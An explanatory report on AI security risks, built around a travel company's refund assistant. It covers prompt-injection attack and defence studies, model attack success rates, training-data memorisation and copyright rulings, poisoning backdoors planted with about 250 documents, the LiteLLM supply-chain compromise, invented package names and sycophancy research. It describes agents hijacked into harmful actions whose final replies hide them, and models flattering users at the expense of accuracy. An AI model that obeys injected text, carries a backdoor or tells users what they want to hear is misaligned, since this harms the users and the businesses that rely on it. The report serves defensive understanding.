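Training on known attacks may be too narrow, but He et al. found that collecting more of them can backfire. They used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks.

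At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. These percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks respectively (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so neither percentage estimates everyday risk.

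The larger collection of attacks gave a worse result in three of the four set-ups, but in two of those three the differences were only one and two tasks. In the fourth, it did better by one task. The study is therefore good evidence that more attacks do not guarantee a safer agent, but weak evidence that they usually make it less safe.

He and colleagues think the tools found a few tricks and kept rewording them. To check this, they had a language model rate how well the techniques in each collection explained unfamiliar attacks. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, this score levelled off at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That plateau fits their explanation, though the score depends on another model's judgement.

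The PIPETTE system gives its attack tool an extra reward of s × (1 − e), where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if not, and e is the share of the attack that known techniques explain. A successful attack that only rewords a known technique therefore earns almost nothing extra. PIPETTE then trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether outside text is meant to redirect it and whether the planned action serves the user's request.

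With this training, adaptive attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks for each of three models. The rate was highest for gpt-oss-20b, at 10%, down from 92.5% with only OpenAI's instruction hierarchy.

The attackers in this test were probably much weaker than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used a small model to write the attacks and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. Against Meta-SecAlign they succeeded on only 12.5% of tasks, compared with 96% in that paper, though the two tests may have used different versions of Meta-SecAlign. A more capable attacker might well get past PIPETTE more than 10% of the time.

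### The arithmetic of persistence

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if an attacker can easily make many attempts. As with the malicious e-mails earlier, a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 independent attempts. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces that chance to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts is back at 63%. In general, if the chance per attempt is a small number p, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1/p attempts.

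An average rate can also hide large differences between tasks. If every one of 100 tasks has a 1% chance of falling to each attempt, about 63 will have fallen after 100 attempts. If one task always falls and the other 99 never do, the average is also 1%, but after 100 attempts only that one task has fallen. For k tasks with chances p₁ to pₖ, the expected share that falls within n attempts is

1 − [(1 − p₁)ⁿ + … + (1 − pₖ)ⁿ] / k

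When the chances differ, this is lower than the figure for k tasks that all have the average chance.

CAISI's results illustrate the effect. Its attacks on five harmful tasks had an average success rate of 57%, which rose to 80% after 25 attempts. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on all five tasks, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. But the formula ignores attackers who learn from their failures, who can do better than it predicts.

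*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, a participant had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep its final reply from revealing the action. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

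Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. However, they knew exactly which action to trigger and could see the conversation in advance. The researchers therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Attacks developed against one model can also work on others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. A company that chooses a less robust model may therefore face attacks developed for a more robust one.

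### The latest rates

Developers publish some attack success rates in their system cards. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, supplies one of the tests they use. The Decoder reports that test's results for a model from November 2025 in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and for two newer models in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat gives figures from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026.

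| Model and test | Attempts | Attacker succeeds | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
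| The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The rows come from several tests, so small differences between them mean little. For example, single attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeed 0.5% of the time in the competition and 4.7% of the time here, where the test uses attacks that The Decoder calls "very strong". Still, the best models seem to have improved a great deal, and the choice of model now makes a large difference.

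The results for Opus 4.5 roughly fit the independence assumption over 10 attempts, but not over 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time within 10 attempts and 99% of the time within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

The agent's task matters as much as the number of attack attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test but often failed when it operated a computer through its screen. A travel company would therefore learn almost nothing from the coding result about how well an assistant that reads e-mail resists prompt injection.

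Resistance also depends on the route of the attack. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The failure rate was therefore 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect ones, almost 300 times as high. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in an earlier OpenAI model. The indirect rate matters more for the refund assistant.

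### Can anyone solve the problem completely?

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5. The best evidence for optimism, from the same article, is that attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. That result does not establish that attacks never succeed, and Opus 5 failed in 2.0% of cases in Gray Swan's test.

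In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, who says it shows that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof adapts work by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, imagines a policy that divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A checker is a program that accepts a statement about a prompt only if the statement is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. In the first version of the theorem, prompts can be of any length and the system has unlimited computing power. There are then infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text. The argument continues as follows:

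1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n".
2. Only finitely many programs have a length of n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through the unacceptable prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
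4. This search program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code. For a large enough n, it is shorter than n.
5. A program shorter than n would then output x, which contradicts the statement the checker had just verified. So the checker can never verify the statement, although it is true for infinitely many prompts.

A second version applies to real systems, whose context windows are finite but so large that nobody could test every possible prompt.

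Vassilev's proof seems to establish less than NIST's announcement claims, and it doesn't fully support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of computer programs, which a filter doesn't need to know to block a harmful prompt. The search in the third step also assumes that software can already list the unacceptable prompts. And a filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but it would let no attack through.

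Even if its conclusion is correct, Vassilev's theorem gives no success rate for attacks and no method for finding one. A system could still be built so that successful attacks exist but take more effort to find than they are worth. Vassilev recommends aiming for this by searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. He counts limits on actions among the guardrails, but his theorem is about judging prompts, and an assistant with no payment tool cannot issue a refund whatever the prompt contains.

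The experiments are a better reason for pessimism about the models themselves, because people keep finding attacks that work. No current design guarantees that a model will treat the text of an e-mail as data rather than as instructions.

### Whether the remaining risk is tolerable

Pessimism about models does not settle whether a company can use them safely, because a company can tolerate some deceived models if the deception leads to little harm. Repeating an attack pays if

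p × G > c

where p is the chance of success per attempt, G is the attacker's gain and c is the cost of an attempt. If a diverted refund is worth $200 and another e-mail costs one cent, the attack pays unless p is below 1 in 20,000. If each attempt takes a dollar's worth of work, the threshold rises to 1 in 200, which is about the rate for the best model in Gray Swan's competition.

Better models and filters lower p, but the travel company can also lower G. If its payment software sends refunds only to the card that paid for the booking, an attacker gains nothing by putting his own card number in an e-mail, however persuasive the e-mail is. The company can also give the assistant access only to the records of the customer it is serving, so it can't reveal other customers' passport numbers.

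Some losses would remain. A customer might still trick the assistant into refunding a non-refundable ticket to his own card. But the company knows who he is and can require approval for refunds above $100. If customers try this 500 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed and no refund exceeds $100, the company loses at most $1,000 a year. It may reasonably accept that loss, as shops accept some theft.

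This case is strong for an assistant with a narrow job but weaker for an agent that shops on the open web, which has to read strangers' pages and pay sellers it has never dealt with. A spending limit helps, but the fake licence fee that Zscaler found was probably small enough to fall within one. Agents that run code are even harder to contain. CAISI found that its attacks often got an agent to download and run a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer.

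Anthropic considers even a 1% success rate for prompt injection attacks on its browser agent a meaningful risk and says no browser agent is immune. For tasks as open-ended as browsing, a company may have to ask a person for approval each time the agent wants to buy something or run a program, and the request must show what the agent is actually about to do.

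## Memorised data, poisoned data and untrusted components

The travel company can choose which e-mails its refund assistant reads and limit how much the assistant pays out, but it has much less control over what other people put into the assistant beforehand. The model may have stored private or copyrighted text during training, an attacker may have planted documents in the training data, and someone may have tampered with the software that connects the model to the company's systems.

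### Why a model stores some text

If a passage appears on thousands of web pages, pretraining pushes up the probabilities of the same tokens thousands of times, and the model may learn to reproduce the passage word for word. Models can also memorise distinctive text. The words "Your refund will arrive within" have many continuations in the training data, so the model divides probability among them, but a rare name followed by "can be reached on" may have only one.

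Researchers don't fully understand why models store some passages and not others, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025). The paper also distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a text if someone could reconstruct the text by examining the model in any way. Extraction means getting the model to output the text. Successful extraction is therefore evidence of memorisation, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised the text.

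### Extraction as a probability

The standard test for memorisation splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix and checks whether it reproduces the suffix exactly. Testers usually make the model pick the most probable token at every step, so the result is either yes or no. Most products pick tokens with some randomness, so it is more useful to know how often the model would produce the suffix. For a suffix of 50 tokens, the probability of producing it, p, is the product of the 50 token probabilities.

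Software can calculate p by running the model over the passage once, without generating anything. Because p is a product, it is only about 0.5% even if the model gives every token a probability of 90%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token. Models almost never reach that level on text they have not memorised. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's LLaMA 1 30B had a p of about 35%, so someone would need about three attempts on average to get it.

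Private data is often much shorter than 50 tokens, but the same reasoning applies. A random guess at a ten-digit telephone number has a one in ten billion chance of being right. If a model produces a particular person's number once in a thousand attempts, it has almost certainly memorised the number.

### What researchers found in open and commercial models

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to 200 books and 14 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used for training. The researchers split a window of 100 tokens into two halves, with the first as the prefix and the second as the suffix. They then moved the window forward ten characters and repeated the process to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows.

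Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part, as far as this method could detect. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book when given only the first few words of the first chapter. An average over all 200 books would not show these exceptions.

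The 0.1% threshold may also make extraction look harder than it is. Cooper and colleagues mention later work in which they could often extract passages near that threshold almost word for word on the first attempt by always choosing the most probable token.

The method is harder to use on commercial models because it requires the probability of each token, which their developers often withhold, and because it works better on models that continue a text than on chatbots that reply to it. Some of the clearest evidence about a commercial chatbot comes from a German court case and was obtained with very simple questions.

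### Two courts on whether a model contains a copy

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely upheld its claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). The court dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters.

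Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics but disagreed about whether the model contained copies. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex, and because ChatGPT reproduced them when a user simply asked for the text of the song. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that this counted as reproduction under EU law. It also held that the exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them, did not apply. MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

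A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached a different result. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image-generating model, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about copying during training because it could not show that any copying took place in the UK, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. It also dropped its claim about the model's output after Stability agreed to block the relevant prompts.

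That left the claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy but found that Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce any of Getty's works. Getty won only on a narrow trademark point, because some generated images showed its watermark.

The two findings about the models could both be right. Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that whether a model contains a copy depends on the model and the work, so one model may store nine lyrics while another stores none of Getty's photographs. The legal question on appeal in London is different. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission to argue that a model can be an infringing copy even if nobody made an actual copy, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced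 the hearing at the Court of Appeal in 2026. If Getty wins that argument, a British claim of this kind might not require proof of memorisation.

This matters to the travel company even though it did not train the model. Cooper and colleagues point out that courts can order the destruction of infringing material, which could include a model. If that happened to the model behind the refund assistant, the assistant would need a new one.

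### Why deleting a record does not delete it from a model

If the company has trained its assistant further on old customer e-mails and a customer asks it to erase her data, an employee can delete her row from the database, but the model has no such row. Each training example slightly changes a great many parameters, which also reflect many other examples. Deleting her e-mail after training leaves those parameters unchanged. In a Munich case, OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify specific data inside the model, but the court did not require this.

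The reliable remedy is to train again from a version of the model that was never trained on the e-mail, which is expensive. Developers also experiment with unlearning, which is further training that makes a model stop producing a text, but the model may still produce it in response to a different prompt. An output filter can block an exact telephone number but miss the same number written out in words.

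Preventing the problem is easier. Developers can remove duplicates and personal data before training. The travel company can keep customer records out of training and let the assistant retrieve them when needed. It can then erase a customer's data by deleting the documents, the search entries made from them and any notes the assistant has saved. The company can also test a model for memorised text, but only for text it already has. It usually can't see the developer's training data, so it doesn't know which strangers' numbers to test for.

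### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training examples to alter how a model behaves. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, so the model can pass the usual tests.

Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as a percentage of the training data. If r is the share of tokens the attacker must control, D the number of tokens in the training data and L the length of a poisoned document, then

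documents needed = r × D / L

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker poisons 0.1% of the training tokens. At that rate, the attacker would need about 7,100 documents of 1,680 tokens each for a model trained on 12 billion tokens, and about 155,000 for one trained on 260 billion. Large models would then be safer because developers train them on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this is wrong for the backdoors they tested. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each contained the start of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double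 the amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

A successful backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

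A percentage can therefore be a badly misleading safety target. A developer that has vetted 99.99% of 260 billion tokens still has 26 million unvetted tokens, about 60 times as many as the attack used. An attacker can write 250 web pages in an afternoon, and adding more clean text to the training data does not seem to weaken their effect much.

### What the poisoning experiments leave open

A backdoor that makes an assistant send refunds to a stranger would be much worse than one that makes it produce gibberish, but Souly and colleagues did not plant anything like that in pretraining. Their other pretraining backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. They leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples.

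The researchers did produce harmful behaviour at a later stage. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results when they trained it through OpenAI's public service.

The largest model the researchers trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest models in use. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the training that turns a model into an assistant. The German backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. They acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete attack from a planted document to a finished product, so their results do not establish that 250 web pages can take over ChatGPT.

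The travel company is probably more exposed when it trains a model on its own data. A stranger who e-mails the company controls only the question in a training example, because an employee writes the answer. A contractor hired to write example answers controls both, which is closer to what the experiments assumed.

Developers can filter training data, continue training on clean text and search finished models for backdoors. A filter can spot random tokens fairly easily, but it may miss a poisoned document that reads like any other. Testing is hard because the tester doesn't know the trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and trying similar phrases reveals little because the poisoned models mostly behaved normally when given one. Limits on payments still help, because they apply whether an e-mail or a backdoor caused the model to attempt the payment.

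### The refund assistant's supply chain

The base model is only one of the parts that an outsider could change. NIST's generative AI supplement has a category for such risks, which it calls value chain and component integration. For the refund assistant, the chain might look like this:

| Part | What could go wrong | Control | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Someone replaces the file the company downloads | Compare its checksum with the developer's | A backdoor already in the developer's own file |
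| Fine-tuning data | A contractor plants examples | Record who wrote each example and review a sample | A few examples that look ordinary |
| Retrieval index | Someone edits a policy page or adds a document with hidden instructions | Restrict who can edit, and log changes | False text from an approved editor |
| Tool connectors | A connector to the e-mail or payment system does more than it should | Review the code and limit its permissions | Misuse of the permissions it needs |
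| Software libraries | An attacker publishes a malicious update | Fix the exact version | Malware in the version the company fixed |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code, but a matching code shows only that the file is the one the developer released.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a popular Python library that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. Programmers install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. In March 2026 attackers gained access through a security tool and published two malicious versions of the library on PyPI.

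In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) give the company's understanding of what happened. The automated system that tested and published LiteLLM also ran Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. Attackers had compromised Trivy a few days earlier. LiteLLM had not specified which version of Trivy to use, so its system ran the compromised one. The passwords for publishing LiteLLM were stored in the same environment, where Trivy could read them.

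On 24 March the attackers used the stolen access to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Uninstalling the package did not undo the theft, so LiteLLM told affected users to replace every password and key on the machine. For the travel company, those could include the key to its payment system.

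The accounts disagree about the scale. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) cites a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. On PyPI's timeline, the first user report arrived after 79 minutes, by which time the packages were already gone according to LiteLLM. PyPI runs the registry and received the reports, so its figures are probably more accurate. Neither download count gives the number of victims, because one company's automated systems can download a package many times.

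PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took the newest version. The count Willison cites also found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of these allowed a version containing the malware. The travel company could have installed the malware through one of these packages without choosing LiteLLM itself. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the software, were not affected because the image fixed the version of every package.

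PyPI recommends two controls. A lock file lists the exact version and checksum of every package, so the installer cannot pick up a new release unnoticed. A cooldown makes the installer ignore releases published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have been more than enough here, since PyPI quarantined LiteLLM within three hours and Telnyx, another package attacked that week, within four.

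Neither control detects malware. A company that created its lock file during the attack would have locked in the malicious version. A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the problem during the wait, and it delays urgent security fixes unless the company exempts them. Testing the refund assistant's answers would not have helped either, because the malware didn't need to change any of them.

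### Package names that models invent

The attackers had to steal access to a real package, but a language model can make that step unnecessary by recommending a package that doesn't exist. Models can guess package names wrongly, and plausible names are easy to make up. If an attacker registers the invented name and puts malware behind it, the next programmer who follows the model's advice installs the malware. *PackMonitor* (2026) explains that attackers can query popular models in bulk, collect the names the models invent most often and register those first.

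Spracklen and colleagues (2025) ran one of the first large studies of invented package names, *We Have a Package for You!* According to *PackMonitor*, they put about 40,000 programming questions to 16 models and collected more than a million package recommendations. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that the rate of invented names depended on the model, its size and the programming language.

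*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives more recent rates for eight models. Without defences, the models invented 24.7% of the roughly 80,000 Python package names they gave. The rate would have been 32.3% if Python's standard-library modules, which don't appear in the registry, had been counted as invented. Retrieval reduced the 24.7% rate to 11.5%, but DoLa, a decoding method meant to make output more factual, raised it to 32.3%. The eight included very small models, and one with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of the names it gave across all the languages tested. The leading commercial models may do much better.

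Checking that a package exists before installing it catches a hallucinated name only until an attacker registers that name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) uses a more useful definition here, which counts a package as hallucinated if it does not exist or was first registered after the model's training data ends, since the model could not have learned about it. A company can apply the same rule by treating any package registered after its model's training cutoff as suspect. This rule will flag some legitimate new packages and miss fake ones that attackers registered before the cutoff.

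If a coding agent builds the refund assistant's next connector, it may install a package without anyone reading the name. The travel company can restrict the agent to a list of packages that an employee has approved. This blocks packages with invented names unless the employee approves one, but it probably wouldn't have blocked LiteLLM, which was likely to be on the list.

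## Sycophancy, over-reliance and uniform output

A tester can find an invented policy or a successful injection by examining what the refund assistant writes and does. Other failures depend on how people respond to the assistant and how widely its model is used. The assistant may give in to a customer who argues, and the employee who reviews its work may approve it without reading it and miss a mistake. If other travel companies use the same model, they may all make that mistake around the same time.

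### How training on preferences rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

Much of it probably comes from training on human feedback. The model that learns people's preferences in that training, called a reward model, gives each answer a score r, and developers commonly assume that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

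If raters chose the answer that agreed with them 70% of the time when both answers were equally accurate, agreement would add ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, to an answer's score. If they chose the accurate answer only 65% of the time when both were equally agreeable, because checking a fare rule takes effort, accuracy would add about 0.62 points. Assuming the two effects add up, a false answer that agrees with the user would score 0.23 points more than a true one that doesn't. Raters would pick the false answer only 56% of the time, but training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

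Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy describes sycophantic models as tailoring their responses to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators". Developers can counteract this by also rewarding accuracy, but the result depends on how they weight the rewards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI got that balance wrong in an update to GPT-4o, which it released over 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

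OpenAI published two explanations of GPT-4o's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says that the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that isolates the cause.

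Before its release, the update generally did well in automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

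The user trial was a particularly poor way to find this problem. It relied on signs that people liked the answers, including the thumbs-up button. OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn more thumbs-ups, so an overly flattering model could be expected to pass.

By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let such problems block a launch.

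### How often models side with users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon compared how often models and people endorse a user's actions. They gave 11 models three sets of messages and counted how often the replies explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

- On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 points higher, or about 87%.
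- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers had chosen only posts where Reddit users had voted that the writer was in the wrong, so the human figure is 0%.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The paper, published in *Science*, sums this up as models affirming users "49% more often" than people do. That appears to mean percentage points, since no rate can be 49% higher than a baseline of zero. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, the rates also leave out replies that didn't explicitly take a side. The median model took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it probably endorsed about a tenth of the full set outright.

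These models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, which are now old. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Their software shows a model a question, the answer it gave earlier and a line of pushback from a user, then asks the question again. Because a model may change its answer anyway, the software repeats each test without the pushback:

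effect = share of answers that change with pushback − share that change without it

Most of the results come from 240 short moral stories, where the model has to say whether an action was wrong or acceptable. Some pushback stated the opposite opinion, and some challenged the answer without stating one. Four of the models show how different the results can be:

| Model | Effect of an opposing opinion | Effect of a mild challenge |
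|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Across ten models, the ranking for giving way to a user's opinions had almost no relation to the ranking for giving way to a user's challenges, with an average correlation of −0.01. A single "sycophancy score" can therefore put either Sonnet 4.6 or Sonnet 5 ahead, depending on whether the test uses opinions or challenges. Opus 5 did not give way to either.

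Models were also much easier to sway when they were unsure. Huang and Zhang had each model judge every story 21 times before any pushback. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5's 21 answers were most divided, an opposing opinion had an effect of 91.7 points, compared with 25.5 over all the stories. An average over mostly easy questions can badly understate the problem for a travel company, because customers argue about the unclear cases. Suppose pushback changes 2% of the refund assistant's answers to clear questions and 60% of its answers to unclear ones. Pushback then changes 7.8% of all answers if one question in ten is unclear, but 31% if half are.

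A model that changes its answer sometimes improves it. The moral stories have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Under pressure, one model worked through the problem again and corrected its mistakes, while another abandoned correct answers without doing any written work. An employee who asks the refund assistant "are you sure?" may therefore learn very little from the reply.

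Sycophancy does not seem to be falling steadily. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports mean sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The rise between 2.0 and 2.5 was small and concentrated in certain models and types of question, but the later fall only returned the score to about the Gemini 2.0 level.

### What agreement does to the user

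Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model set up to either endorse or criticise their behaviour. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends.

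| Experiment | Participants | Feeling of being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with friendly or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more inclined to use the model again after reading them. Training a model on ratings like these would make it more sycophantic.

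The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so part of the difference may come from the critical model making people feel less right. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people who grew more certain may have had good reason to.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included the missing comparison and got a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI model or went straight to their decision. The model was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. But people who chatted with it ended up further from their initial leanings than people who didn't. The gap between participants who leaned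 in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations.

Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected the gap to widen, but it shrank. Studying the model's output alone would probably not have improved their predictions, because most of its arguments supported the user. Conlon and Schwardmann think the model's useful information outweighed its flattery. When they made the model more sycophantic, the gap shrank less but was still no wider than without AI.

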